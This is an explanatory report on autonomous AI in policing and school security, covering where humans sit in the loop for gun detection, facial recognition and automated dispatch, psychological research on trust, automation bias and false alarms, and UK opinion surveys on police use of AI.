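# Public trust in autonomous AI for safety and policing, and the case for human oversight

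## Autonomous systems in policing and what it means to trust them

Police forces, schools and private security firms use artificial intelligence (AI) to match faces, spot weapons on camera, locate gunfire, estimate where crime is likely and patrol streets and buildings. Most of this software passes information to a person, who decides what to do with it. Some of it acts by itself, such as by locking a school's doors or requesting a patrol car. Public debate about these systems focuses on trust and on human oversight, which is a person's power to approve, correct or stop what a machine does. Both terms have several meanings, and people who use them differently easily misunderstand each other.

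### One alert, three arrangements

Software monitoring a security camera at the entrance of a secondary school flags a dark object in a student's hand as a possible gun. The response over the next minute depends on where in the process the school and its supplier have placed a person.

Gun-detection software from the American company ZeroEyes sends an image to the company's operations centre, where dispatchers decide whether the object is a threat before they tell the police or the school, according to KTNV's *Las Vegas private school adds AI gun detection technology to campus security*. Education Week (2025) reported that VOLT, a competitor, employs validators around the world who watch a few seconds of video from before and after the suspicious moment, while schools that buy from Omnilert, a third company, can choose to have their own officials monitor the alerts. Baltimore County in Maryland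 uses Omnilert and has its school safety staff review the alerts. If staff validate an alert, safety personnel notify the police, and if they cancel it, nothing happens, according to The Baltimore Banner.

Under a cancellation rule, the software would call the police itself after thirty seconds unless a person watching cancelled the call. The reviewer would have the same picture and the same information as under the approval rule, but police would now come even if the reviewer had stepped away from the desk. ASIS International's *A Colorado School District Listens for Lockdowns* describes a similar system for gunshots. Sensors that detect a shot trigger a lockdown, which emergency responders can overturn with special key cards once they arrive. The lockdown and the loudspeaker warnings take about three seconds, so a person can undo the lockdown but has no real chance to prevent it.

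In the last version, the software acts without human approval. Phoenix Academy, a charter school in High Point, North Carolina, had such a system by 2019, according to Campus Security Today's *How New Technology Increases Safety Against Gun Violence in U.S. Schools* (2019). Like the Colorado system, it responds to gunfire, which its sensors recognise by sound and infrared. The software then adds the incident to the queue of open calls at the city's 911 centre and requests immediate dispatch. Police Magazine described the request as needing no human intervention.

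Engineers, soldiers and lawyers call these arrangements human *in the loop*, *on the loop* and *out of the loop*. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves. With a human on the loop, the system acts on its own, but a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody is assigned to approve or stop the action. Much of this vocabulary comes from arguments about weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) used it to sort armed robots by whether a person must order each use of force, can override it, or has no part in it. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) still uses this scheme for military AI, with "off the loop" as another name for the last arrangement.

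Human Rights Watch also counted a weapon as fully autonomous if a human was nominally on the loop but supervision was so limited that the person was effectively absent. Applied to policing, that standard puts the Colorado lockdown out of the loop when it starts. A weaker definition of human-in-the-loop has also spread among police. Police1's *AI*, a guide for commanders, defines the term as a requirement that a person review AI output before anyone makes an operational or legal decision. Review is weaker than approval because a person can look at every alert and still lack the time, information or authority to reject one.

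The labels describe individual acts, so one product can carry several. Fox News described schools in southern New Jersey where analysts at ZeroEyes must confirm a weapon before any alert goes out, after which the buildings lock down automatically. The alert has a human in the loop, but the lockdown has no separate human check. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the US Department of Defense, similarly found that a military machine's mission consists of many changing functions, each of which can divide the work between human and computer differently. *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) cites that finding to argue against ranking whole machines by "level of autonomy". When a whole system is described as having a human in or out of the loop, the description is therefore best read as shorthand for the act that matters most.

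An approval step also can't stop alerts that reach police another way. In October 2025, Baltimore County police searched a group of teenagers at gunpoint over a bag of crisps. Safety staff had already cancelled the alert, but police came because the school's principal had separately reported it to the school's police officer.

Suppliers who leave out human review do so to save time. Campus Security Today put the average length of a school shooting at 12.5 minutes and argued that existing ways of passing information to officers waste some of that time. Human review also takes time. Baltimore County Public Schools (2025) reported that its staff cancelled that October alert one to two minutes after it arrived. But a gunshot sensor responds to an apparent shot, while camera software has to judge an object by its appearance before anything has happened, and such software has mistaken a clarinet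 for a gun. That probably explains why the camera suppliers keep a reviewer, though the industry has not settled the matter. Security Today (2026) still raised the question of whether an AI flag should be enough to notify the police immediately or whether someone should verify it first.

### Self-direction

People often call all of these systems "autonomous", which hides the difference between self-direction and competence. *Self-direction* is a system's choosing what to do next without a human instruction for that particular act. Bradshaw and colleagues separate self-directedness, or freedom from outside control, from self-sufficiency, the ability to manage a task unaided, and show that either can exceed the other. NASA's early Mars rovers could do more by themselves than their engineers allowed, because the consequences of failure were so serious. The opposite error is to let a machine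 act freely in a situation beyond its abilities. A school could make that error by changing one setting to connect its gun-detection cameras directly to the police dispatch queue. The system would gain self-direction but would be no better at telling a gun from a clarinet.

Robots that run without a human operator also differ in how far they direct themselves. Kim, Anthis and Sebo (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction*, reviewed 500 papers and found that 235 defined autonomy or implied a definition. In 178 of those, autonomy meant that no human operates the robot while it runs. Kim and colleagues call this operational autonomy and also describe other kinds. One is intentional autonomy, the robot's pursuit of a goal that it represents internally. A robot that wanders at random with no operator and no goal has operational but not intentional autonomy. Another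 kind is the share of the robot's behaviour that its designers left open before switching it on.

Systems that can run with a human out of the loop differ widely in how much they leave to the machine. The High Point sensor calls the 911 centre without anyone's approval, but its designers fixed that response in advance and gave it no other, so it is self-directed only in the limited sense that a thermostat is. A self-driving car works out its own path through traffic. An AI agent, a program that uses a language model to plan and carry out a task in several steps, may choose among actions that nobody listed beforehand.

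In all of these systems, humans are "out of the loop" only at the moment the system acts. People still install the sensors, write the rules and pay for them, and human officers respond to the call.

### What is in use in 2026

The table gives the ordinary arrangement for each kind of system. An agency can change the placement by changing a policy or a setting.

| System | What the machine does | What a person does | Usual place |
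|---|---|---|---|
| Live facial recognition | Compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist and flags possible matches | An officer looks at the match and decides whether to stop anyone | In the loop |
| Retrospective facial recognition | Searches a database for a face from an earlier recording and returns candidates | An analyst or detective picks a candidate, or none, and investigates | In the loop |
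| Camera gun detection | Flags objects that look like firearms | A reviewer validates or cancels the alert | In the loop |
| Gunshot detection | Recognises and locates gunfire | A dispatcher decides whom to send, except where the request is automatic | In the loop, sometimes out |
| Risk scores | Rank places or people by estimated risk | A commander, officer or court decides what to do with the ranking | In the loop |
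| Patrol robots | Travel a route and send back video | A guard watches from elsewhere and decides on any response | On the loop for movement, in the loop for the response |
| Drones | Fly to a call or along a route with a camera | A pilot steers, or supervises an automated flight | In or on the loop |
| Self-driving patrol cars | Drive and gather video and sensor data | Staff at a command centre use the data and decide on any response | On the loop for driving, in the loop for the response |
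| AI agents built on language models | Carry out a task in several steps through other software | Someone sets the task, and may or may not approve each step | Anywhere, depending on permissions |

Most police systems recommend or alert, and few act on their own. Mobile machines choose their path but not whom to arrest. This is true even of the newest, a self-driving patrol car that the Miami-Dade sheriff in Florida put on a twelve-month trial in October 2025. Cardona's *When the patrol car drives itself* presents the car as a source of live video and data for human staff. The actions that systems do take automatically are mostly narrow, such as starting a lockdown or requesting dispatch.

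Even when a system only issues alerts, little may separate an alert from police action. Gunshot detection systems typically send alerts directly to dispatchers, and POP Center's *Gunshot Detection* notes that they can also reach officers' mobile phones. An officer who gets an alert by phone can ignore it, so a human is in the loop, but that same officer drives to the scene, and nobody further from the danger has checked the alert first.

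Any such inventory is incomplete. Police1 points out that much police AI arrives inside products that agencies already own, such as dispatch and records software that spots anomalies, video tools that find and blur objects, and number-plate readers that match vehicles. A routine contract renewal can add features that no chief has debated. Officers also try public chatbots on their own, even in agencies that forbid it. The language-model tools that Police1 describes mostly help draft reports and other paperwork rather than act on cases as agents. Nobody seems to have a firm count even for gun detection in schools, which suppliers advertise heavily. Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* (2026) reports only that hundreds of American school buildings are thought to use some form of it.

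### Trust, support and reliance

*Trust* is a person's willingness to be vulnerable to a system or an institution because they expect it to act well. Someone who faces a police camera is vulnerable to both. The software may misidentify them, and the police force decides who goes on the watchlist, what counts as grounds for a stop and how officers behave when they arrive. A person can trust either one without trusting the other. *Support* is agreement that a technology should be used. *Reliance* is whether a person follows, checks or ignores a system's output.

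Suppose a mother supports the gun-detection cameras at her son's school but does not trust the software. She has read about the clarinet and expects more mistakes of that kind. But she fears a missed gun more than a false alarm, the school has no metal detectors, and she thinks the safety staff who check each picture are sensible. Her support depends on her trust in them. If the school replaced them with an automatic call to armed police, she might well withdraw her support, even though the software had not changed. If a pollster asked her whether schools should use AI to find guns, she would say yes, but it would be wrong to report her answer as trust in AI.

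Conversely, someone may oppose live facial recognition because they believe it picks out faces very accurately and do not trust their local police with such an effective tool.

Unlike these two people, the reviewer who sees the picture on the screen and the officer who gets the call rely on the system in the sense that matters for safety. Their actions may not match their attitudes. A dispatcher may think an alert is probably false but send a car because the protocol requires it. A detective may say that a face match is only a lead and then look for no other suspect. Whether people's reliance fits the system's real accuracy is a separate question, and Police1 already warns commanders about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much.

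Policing also separates the person who relies on a system from the person harmed by its mistakes. A passenger in a self-driving taxi risks their own safety, but when an officer acts on a false gun alert, most of the risk falls on a student who was never asked whether he was willing to be vulnerable. An opinion poll of the public and an experiment on officers therefore measure different things in different people, and neither can substitute for the other.

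Two empirical questions remain. The first is whether people rely on these systems when they have to act, whatever they say about trust or support. The second is whether a person in the loop makes the systems safer or mostly approves what the machine would have done anyway.

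## How people decide to trust an automated system

The theory that most researchers use to explain trust in machines began as a theory of trust between people at work. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, whether or not one can monitor or control that party. Researchers who studied autopilots and factory controls later adapted the theory to automation, and it then spread to research on AI. Most of the theory applies well to machines, but the part about motives does not, and that part matters a great deal in policing.

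### Ability, benevolence and integrity

Mayer and colleagues traced trust to three beliefs about the other party. *Ability* is skill at the task. *Benevolence* is wanting to do good to the trusting person, apart from any profit motive. *Integrity* is keeping to principles that the trusting person finds acceptable. People also differ in how readily they trust others in general, which matters most before they know anything about the other party.

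A person can hold some of the three beliefs without the others. A resident may think her local officers are good at finding suspects and follow their own rules, but still doubt that they care about people on her street.

Mayer and colleagues also distinguished trust from predictability and cooperation. A boss who always punishes employees for bringing him bad news is predictable, but they won't risk telling him any. People may also cooperate because they have no alternative. If a facial recognition camera stands outside the only entrance to a station, a commuter walking past it doesn't show whether she trusts it.

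Their definition covers only a party that seems to act by its own will, and a camera has no will of its own. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) addresses this by describing three kinds of information on which people can base trust in a machine. *Performance* is what the machine does and how reliably, and corresponds to ability. *Process* is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation, and corresponds to integrity. *Purpose* is why its designers built it and whether people are using it for that, and takes the place of benevolence. Lee and See argued that a machine has no intentions but embodies those of its designers. When people ask about the purpose of a police camera, they are soon asking about the police force that runs it.

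### Calibration, misuse and disuse

Lee and See call trust *calibrated* when it matches what the machine can do. Trust above that level leads to *misuse* (relying on the machine too much), and trust below it leads to *disuse* (relying on it too little). Parasuraman and Riley had set out those two terms in 1997. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew failed to step in when the automated navigation malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Their example of disuse is some paper mill operators who rejected automatic controllers and so lost their benefits.

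Parasuraman and Riley added a third failing, *abuse*, in which designers and managers automate a task without due regard for how well people can do the work that remains. A police force might do this by buying twenty camera feeds and assigning one officer to check every alert while also answering the radio. Abuse can promote both misuse and disuse, so a badly designed job may be why an officer trusts the system too much or too little.

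A person's trust can also match a machine's average capability and still be wrong most of the time. Lee and See therefore consider how much trust changes when the machine's capability changes, and whether it is specific to particular functions and times. For example, if a face-matching system works well at noon and badly at dusk, an operator who trusts it moderately all day will reject good matches at noon and accept bad ones at dusk.

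Trust influences whether people rely on an automated system, but does not fully determine it. An operator, for example, may trust a system yet have no time to switch it on. People also tend to work by hand when they trust themselves more than the machine, though they do not always make that comparison sensibly. In one experiment that Lee and See review, people had more confidence in themselves than in an automatic system that copied their behaviour and performed exactly as well as they did.

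### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without the checking it needs, or to miss what the machine fails to flag. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* describes it as deferring to a system even when contradictory evidence is available. The bias leads to errors of commission, as when an officer stops the wrong man because the software matched his face, and errors of omission, as when a guard ignores a man climbing a fence because no alarm has sounded.

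Workload has a large effect on whether people notice an automated system's failures. Lee and See describe experiments in which people who monitored a highly reliable automatic system while doing other tasks often missed its failures, while people who only monitored it caught almost all of them. To check whether inexperience or unrealistically frequent faults explained the missed failures, researchers repeated the work with experienced pilots and with rare faults, and got the same result. "Bias" may not always be the right word for this, because checking takes time, and someone who rarely checks a machine that rarely fails may be dividing their attention sensibly, even though they will miss some failures.

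*Algorithm aversion* is the opposite tendency, to reject an algorithm, especially after seeing it err, even when it outperforms a person. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, demonstrated it in five studies with about 2,400 participants. In the first, participants acted as admissions officers and predicted how well business students had done on their course. Some began by seeing 15 forecasts from a statistical model, some made 15 of their own, some did both, and some did neither. The first three groups also saw how each student had actually done. Everyone then chose whether to be paid based on the model's forecasts or their own for ten more students, earning a dollar for each forecast that was close enough.

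The model outperformed the humans in all five studies. But people who had seen it perform had less confidence in it and were less likely to choose it, even if they had watched it beat the human forecaster. Dietvorst and colleagues attribute this to people forgiving a human's mistake more readily than the same mistake by a machine. A driver who picks a slow route himself shrugs it off, but if his satnav picks the same route, he hesitates to use the satnav next time.

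People defer to machines too much in some studies and abandon them too quickly in others, and different conditions probably explain most of this conflict. The participants in the aversion studies saw the right answer after every forecast and then made one deliberate choice with money at stake. The people in the monitoring experiments were busy, and nobody told them when they had missed something. Police work includes both conditions. An officer who stops a man in the street and checks his identity usually finds out within minutes if the match was wrong. A detective who builds a case on a wrong match may never find out, in which case the error won't make the detective trust the system less.

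*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), a follow-up by the same three researchers, claims that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its output even slightly. That gives a police force a reason to add human oversight even if it doesn't improve accuracy, because officers might accept a system more readily if they can adjust its output.

### After the first visible error

Some people seem to believe that machines work perfectly or not at all, which psychologists call the *perfect automation schema*. It has two parts: high expectations of automation, and the all-or-none belief that a machine that errs once is broken. In *The Role of Individual Differences as Predictors of Trust in Autonomous Security Robots*, Lyons, Nam and colleagues (2020) measured both parts in 316 people who watched a video of a security robot using a non-lethal weapon on someone. Each part was independently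 associated with trust in the robot, but only high expectations were independently associated with wanting such robots in public places, so the two parts are worth measuring separately. Participants gave their ratings after a single short video, so the study can't show how either belief changes trust over time.

These ideas predict different reactions to a machine's first visible mistake. Suppose a school's gun-detection software runs for a month without an alert, then mistakes an umbrella for a gun. Someone with calibrated trust would change her mind only slightly, because one false alert in a month is weak evidence about the software's reliability, unless the supplier had promised none. Someone who holds the perfect automation schema would conclude that the software doesn't work. Algorithm aversion implies a smaller but more general effect, in which staff lose more faith in the software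 than in a guard who made the same mistake. Automation bias implies that a busy reviewer may not notice the error at all, and that even after an embarrassing error, the reviewer will gradually go back to accepting alerts as the workload grows.

Lee and See report that, in research on industrial controls, most of the loss of trust happens immediately after a fault, and trust recovers slowly if the fault is temporary. If it is permanent, trust keeps falling until operators understand the fault and learn to work around it. A small fault with unpredictable results can reduce trust more than a large but constant one. If the school's staff discover that only black umbrellas at the east door cause trouble, they may well keep using the software.

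Early faults do lasting harm to trust. People trust a system more if it starts well and gets worse than if it starts badly and improves, and operators who have stopped using a system get few chances to see that it has improved. The level of reliability below which trust collapses depends on the system, and the estimates that Lee and See collected range from 60% to 90%.

Trust also depends on the kind of mistake a system makes. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) reports from earlier experiments that trust falls quickly when an algorithm fails at something people consider easy. This is a problem for gun detection, because any adult with a clear view can tell a clarinet or a bag of crisps from a gun. The software's errors therefore look stupid, unlike a wrong forecast of a student's grades.

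### Trust in which AI, to do what?

The review by Everett and colleagues represents the current view among psychologists. Its main point is that trust in AI varies with the system, the person and the situation, and that what people say about their trust can differ from what they do. In one preprint they cite, participants said they trusted an AI's moral advice less than a human's, but both kinds of advice changed their minds about equally.

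Everett and colleagues separate *performance trust*, the belief that a system works reliably, from *moral trust*, the belief that it is ethical and sincere. Their relative importance depends on the system. Another preprint compared 20 kinds of AI and found that performance predicted people's trust in Google Maps better than morality did, while the reverse was true for autonomous killer drones. The comparison does not seem to have included police cameras, but trust in them would probably depend more on morality, as with drones, because their output can lead to someone using force. If so, better accuracy figures will persuade fewer sceptics than suppliers hope.

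People's interests also affect how much they trust an automated system. People judge an AI's unfair decision less harshly when they benefit from it, and participants in a simulated drone strike felt less responsible for their decisions when an AI assisted them. Everett and colleagues think researchers have studied this kind of motivated trust too little. In policing, a detective who has no leads and whose supervisor is asking for progress has reasons to believe a face match regardless of how good it is.

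Some philosophers argue that real trust requires a partner with goodwill or a sense of obligation, so a person can rely on software, as on a chair, but cannot trust it. Everett and colleagues reply that even if this is right, people do treat AI as something to trust. In a further preprint, participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". This reply is good enough for predicting behaviour, but it does not address the philosophers' practical worry that talk of trustworthy AI can draw attention away from the people who build and deploy it.

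### Why policing is different

People judge a satnav by its results, but they judge the police by their conduct as well. *Procedural justice theory*, which owes much to the psychologist Tom Tyler, holds that people judge an authority largely by how it makes decisions and how it treats them. They consider whether an officer was consistent, got the facts right, was respectful and let them speak. People often accept a decision that goes against them if they think the police reached it fairly.

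People forgive a failure more easily when they can see good motives behind it. A driver whom police search without finding anything has lost time, but an officer who explains the stop and listens to her shows that he is at least trying to do the right thing. In *Artificial fairness?*, Hobson, Yesberg and colleagues (2021) argue that an algorithm offers much less of this reassurance, because its decisions are opaque and involve no identifiable person. They tested the idea in an experiment on police decisions. Lee and See had drawn a related conclusion from research on personal relationships, that trust based on understanding someone's motives is less fragile than trust based only on their reliability. People may have little besides reliability on which to base their trust in a police machine.

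Procedural justice includes consistency and neutrality, which gives people reasons to find a machine fairer than an officer, since it applies the same rule to everybody and does not act out of anger. But software trained on past police records can repeat past discrimination while appearing impartial, and people cannot explain themselves to a camera. The theory does not predict which of these considerations matters more to the public, so experiments are needed to find out.

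Under this theory, the officer's behaviour also matters. Someone wrongly flagged by a live facial recognition system will normally meet an officer, who may apologise for the mistake or may say only that the computer picked them out. An officer who apologises can supply the good motives that the machine lacks. The problem should therefore be worst where a machine acts alone, or where the officer merely relays the machine's result.

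Most people scanned by police cameras never meet anyone who operates them, so they have to judge the system from a distance. They may base their opinion on how much they trust the institutions behind it, which researchers call *trust transfer*. In *Beyond the machine*, Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2026) surveyed 3,235 people in Britain and Japan and found that those who trusted the government, university scientists and other people more also trusted AI more, after allowing for demographic and attitudinal differences. A survey like this can't rule out that some people are simply more trusting in general. But if trust does transfer, a police force can't repair a poor reputation by buying better software.

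### What "99.9% accurate" leaves out

All of these theories assume that people can tell how reliable a system is. But when a system looks for rare things, even a correct accuracy figure can badly mislead people.

In a hypothetical crowd of 100,000 people walking past a live facial recognition camera, 10 are on the watchlist. If the system flags 90% of those 10 and 0.1% of everyone else, it flags 9 people on the watchlist and about 100 of the other 99,990. Its *precision*, the share of its alerts that are correct, is therefore 9 out of roughly 109, or about 8%.

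The supplier could truthfully call this system 99.9% accurate, because it is right about 99,899 of the 100,000 people. Nearly all of those are people it correctly ignored. A system that flagged no one would be 99.99% accurate by the same measure, since it would be wrong only about the 10 wanted people.

In general, if *b* is the share of passers-by who are on the watchlist, *s* the share of them that the system flags, and *f* the share of everyone else that it flags, then

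precision = (*s* × *b*) ÷ (*s* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*)).

The software determines *s* and *f*, but *b* depends on who is in the street. An alert from this system is strong evidence, since a wanted person is 900 times as likely to trigger one as anyone else (90% divided by 0.1%). But the odds that a given passer-by was wanted were only 1 to 9,999 before the alert, and multiplying them by 900 raises them to about 1 to 11.

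The same software does far better where wanted people are more common:

| Wanted people among 100,000 | Correct alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | about 100 | about 8% |
| 100 | 90 | about 100 | about 47% |
| 1,000 | 900 | about 99 | about 90% |

A tenfold rise in the share of wanted people among passers-by lifts precision from about 8% to about 47% with the same technology. A force could get such a rise by putting the camera where it has good reason to expect the people it is looking for. Just adding names to the list would not be enough, because if the extra people are nowhere near the camera, it has no more wanted people to find, and each passer-by has more faces to be mistaken for.

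People who hear "99.9% accurate" will probably assume that anyone the system flags is almost certainly wanted. An officer who believes this will approach a flagged man as a suspect, even though the odds are about eleven to one that he is not wanted. An officer can misuse the system in this way without being careless.

Experience with the system, by contrast, lowers trust. The first alert an officer receives has a 92% chance of being false, so the "first visible error" will usually be the first alert. There is nearly a two-in-three chance that the first five alerts are all false. False alerts are also much easier to notice than misses, because a false alert ends with an officer talking to the wrong person, while the one wanted person the camera missed walks on. The system will therefore look even less reliable to officers and bystanders than its 8% success rate suggests, and they may start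 to ignore its alerts, including the nine correct ones.

Engineers have known for decades that warnings of rare events are often false. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* showed that car collisions are so rare that even a sensitive warning with a low false-alarm rate will be wrong most of the time it sounds. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, describe a "cry-wolf effect", in which false alarms lead operators to disregard a system's advice. They also cite a finding that a person and an alarm together may do better than the person alone only when false alarms are fairly rare. Parasuraman and Riley blamed much of the disuse of automation on designers who forget how common the event is when they decide how many false alarms to accept in exchange for fewer misses. In a police system that looks for wanted people,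 a stricter setting would produce fewer false alerts but miss more of the people sought.

Reassurance can hide the problem of false alarms for a while. In an experiment that Lee and See cite, people responded more slowly to warnings after false alarms, but rumours that understated the false alarm rate counteracted the delay. A supplier's accuracy claim might affect police officers in the same way.

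### Predictions that experiments can test

Researchers can test procedural justice theory by describing the same police decision to two groups, telling one that an officer made it and the other that an algorithm did. The theory predicts that the second group will think the decision less fair. If a good process makes people more tolerant of bad results, a bad outcome should also reduce trust in the algorithm more than trust in the officer. People who stress the neutrality of machines should expect the difference in perceived fairness to shrink or reverse, at least among participants who distrust their local police.

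To test algorithm aversion, researchers can have a robot and a human guard make the same mistake, then see whose next instruction people follow. If people are averse to algorithms, the robot will lose more followers than the guard. If the perfect automation schema explains this, the loss should be concentrated among people who expected the robot to be perfect. The experiment needs to record both what participants say and what they do, because Everett and colleagues give good reason to think the two will differ.

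Automation bias predicts that an officer who faces a long run of mostly false alerts will accept too many of them, while the cry-wolf effect predicts that he will dismiss too many. Which of these happens may depend on whether he learns how each alert turned out, so an experiment should give that feedback to some participants and withhold it from others. It should also vary how busy participants are and keep real targets as rare as they are on the street, since judging alerts is easier for people who know that half of them are real than for police officers using a watchlist.

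A cheaper experiment could draw on the base-rate problem. Researchers would tell some officers that a system is 99.9% accurate and others that about one in twelve of its alerts is correct, then give both groups the same alerts. If information alone can calibrate trust, the second group should stop fewer innocent people without letting more wanted people go.

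## What opinion surveys find about police use of AI

Most people in British surveys support police use of facial recognition, but far fewer trust AI to make policing decisions by itself. Support for police use of "AI" in general ranges from a third to three-fifths of respondents, depending on the survey.

### Facial recognition

The most rigorous of the recent surveys is *Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology* (2025), commissioned by the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing in England and Wales. It covered 3,920 people aged 16 or over in January 2025. Researchers picked people at random from a panel recruited by home address, and 40% of those invited took part. Asked how far they supported or opposed "the use of facial recognition technology in policing", 64% were in favour, though only 14% strongly. Another 11% were against, and a quarter took neither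 side.

Respondents also read short descriptions of particular uses. One covered live facial recognition, in which a camera on a police van compares passing faces with a watchlist and alerts an officer to a possible match. The officer reviews the match before approaching anyone. The Home Office reports that 88% found this acceptable, but that total combines "always" (24%), "usually" (35%) and "sometimes" (29%). Respondents did not rate a version without the officer's review, so the 88% measures support only for live facial recognition with human review.

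Thirty-six percent of respondents said it was "always acceptable" for police to search their records for a face from a crime scene, while 17% said the same of officers photographing someone in the street to check who they are. Views also varied by location. Four in five accepted live facial recognition at airports, but 37% accepted it on residential streets. Forty-five percent thought it always acceptable to use it in high-crime areas, compared with 14% for low-crime areas. People who live in high-crime areas would be scanned more often and face more false alerts, so they may see this differently from the public as a whole.

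When the Home Office gave respondents a list of possible concerns, 68% chose misuse or hacking, 49% chose false identification of suspects, and only 19% chose unreliable or inaccurate technology. A respondent could consistently choose false identification but not inaccuracy, because even a highly accurate system can produce mostly false alerts. Some respondents may have understood this, though others probably simply chose the more vivid concern.

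Ritchie and Gray, in *Facial recognition technology used by police is now very accurate*, report a later survey of 1,001 people in England and Wales, conducted in January 2026. Almost 80% were comfortable with the police using facial recognition to search for people on watchlists, but only about 55% trusted the police to use it responsibly. So at least roughly a quarter of respondents were comfortable with these searches but did not say they trusted the police to use the technology responsibly.

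These results have not yet been peer reviewed. Ritchie and Gray had asked 1,107 people across the UK the same questions in 2020, when 79% were comfortable and 63% trusted the police. Comfort has hardly changed since then, but trust has fallen by about eight points. This drop is about twice what chance would usually produce between two random samples of this size, although part of it could be because the earlier survey also covered Scotland and Northern Ireland.

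### When the machine decides

The widest-ranging survey is CENTRIC's *Citizen Consultation on the Police Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). CENTRIC, a security research centre at Sheffield Hallam University, questioned 10,114 people aged 14 and over across the UK between April and June 2025. About 61% supported police use of AI and 19% opposed it. 54.9% trusted the police to use AI to support their decisions, but only 36.0% trusted AI to make its own decisions in policing, and 39.7% distrusted it to do so.

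CENTRIC also described 32 uses of AI and measured how acceptable people found each one, how much they trusted it, and how closely they wanted an independent body to monitor it. Acceptance was highest, at 62.4%, for identifying people who sexually exploit children or may do so. It was lowest, at 27.4%, for a system that answers emergency calls and decides whether and when to send officers. Acceptance of automated decisions about suspects and prisoners was only slightly higher, at 29.3%.

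Trust was also lowest for the emergency-call system, at 26.3%, followed by one that decides which prisoners to release early, at 26.6%. The most trusted use, at 54.5%, was a system that buys police uniforms. It detects when stocks are low, assesses what is on sale and places the order itself, so it is just as autonomous as the emergency-call system. People seem to object to a machine making decisions that could seriously harm someone, whereas the police can return a wrong uniform order.

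CENTRIC concludes that people most want independent oversight where AI makes its own decisions in high-risk situations, but the responses to some of its scenarios don't fit that conclusion. Demand for oversight was highest, at 63.7%, for software that reviews evidence and summarises the case before solicitors decide whether to charge anyone. It was second highest, at 62.1%, for a police tool that classifies images of child sexual abuse as real or AI-generated. Demand was second lowest, at 45.2%, for sensors that detect possible unrest at a demonstration and automatically direct police there.

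A better explanation may be how hard a mistake is to notice. If a summary leaves out a witness, the solicitor may never learn that the witness exists, and if the image tool labels a real child as artificial, perhaps nobody will look for her. By contrast, officers sent to a quiet street corner can see that nothing is happening. This is only a guess based on the extremes of the list, because the scenarios differ in many ways, including the crime, the agency and the effect on privacy. Separating the effect of automation from the effects of these other differences requires experiments that change one feature at a time.

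People's greatest worry in the CENTRIC survey was that the police would blame AI when something went wrong. Three-quarters wanted a compulsory accountability process before police deploy an AI system, and fewer than a fifth thought existing accountability was enough. Of the measures CENTRIC asked about, effective accountability ranked highest, with 40.0% saying it would give them considerable trust and the rest expecting limited trust or none, or undecided. Close monitoring came second with 38.5%, and explaining and justifying the system came last with 30.4%.

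Londoners gave a similar answer about human control in a June 2026 poll by the research company Public First. The Police Foundation's *Polling Headlines* (2026) reports that 56% wanted police to use AI only to assist officers, with people making the important decisions. Another 19% would allow extensive use, including for operational decisions, and 6% would ban police AI entirely. Among Londoners over 65, 70% wanted people to make the important decisions. This age group was also the most supportive of police AI overall, which suggests that people do not want human control simply because they are hostile to the technology.

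### Who is in favour

Opinion differs most consistently by age. In the Home Office survey, people aged 55 and over were more likely than others to support facial recognition, and those aged 16 to 34 were more likely to oppose it. The Police Foundation found that 52% of Londoners aged 18 to 24 opposed police use of AI, even though young people are usually more comfortable with new technology than older people are.

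The results on ethnicity are mixed. In the Home Office survey, White respondents were more likely to support police facial recognition, Black respondents were more likely to oppose it, and Asian respondents were more likely to say that using it live to find suspects is never acceptable. But in a late 2022 survey of Londoners, which the London Datastore publishes, support for using live facial recognition to identify serious criminals was seven points higher among Asian residents than among Londoners overall, and five points lower among Black residents. A report for the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, found that comfort with police use varied little between demographic groups.

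Ethnic minority groups therefore need to be considered separately, and we can't assume that minorities as a whole oppose these systems. The Home Office warns that the differences it found between groups may have other explanations. These could include age, since some minority populations are younger than the White population, and experience of the police.

Support for facial recognition varies more with trust in the police than with ethnicity. The Home Office found that 81% of people with complete trust in the police supported it, compared with 30% of those with no trust in them. In the 2022 London survey, people who distrusted the Metropolitan Police were about 25 percentage points less likely to support it. *Live facial recognition*, a study of Londoners during the Covid-19 pandemic, found that people who trusted the police and saw them as legitimate were more willing to accept the technology,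 and that these beliefs seemed to ease their worries about privacy. These findings fit the theory of trust transfer, although surveys taken at one moment can't establish which attitude came first.

But not everyone who distrusts the police rejects their technology. In the Home Office survey, fewer than half (39%) of the people who had no trust in the police opposed facial recognition. Some of the others may think a camera would treat them more fairly than an officer would, or fear crime more than they fear the police.

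### How wording changes the answer

In the first half of 2026, three pollsters asked Londoners about much the same subject and got very different answers. The London mayor's policing office runs a continuous survey, with results on the London Datastore. The polling company Opinium ran another, which Jaffer (2026) reported in *'Orwellian mass surveillance'*. The third was the Public First poll.

| Source | What Londoners were asked about | Support |
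|---|---|---|
| London Datastore | Live facial recognition to identify violent criminals | 77% (over 12 months) |
| Jaffer | Some use of facial recognition by the police | 70% |
| The Police Foundation | Particular police uses of AI, each described | 60% or more for almost every use |
| The Police Foundation | Police use of AI "generally" | 33% |

Forty percent of Londoners opposed police use of AI "generally", even though 77% supported one form of it, live facial recognition, to identify violent criminals. If both figures are right, at least one Londoner in six holds both of these apparently conflicting views. The wording of the questions explains this better than any real conflict of beliefs. Hardly anyone objects to the goal in "identify violent criminals", and the phrase implies that the people identified will be the right ones. Because "AI generally" mentions no benefit, people are left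 to think of whatever they have read about AI lately.

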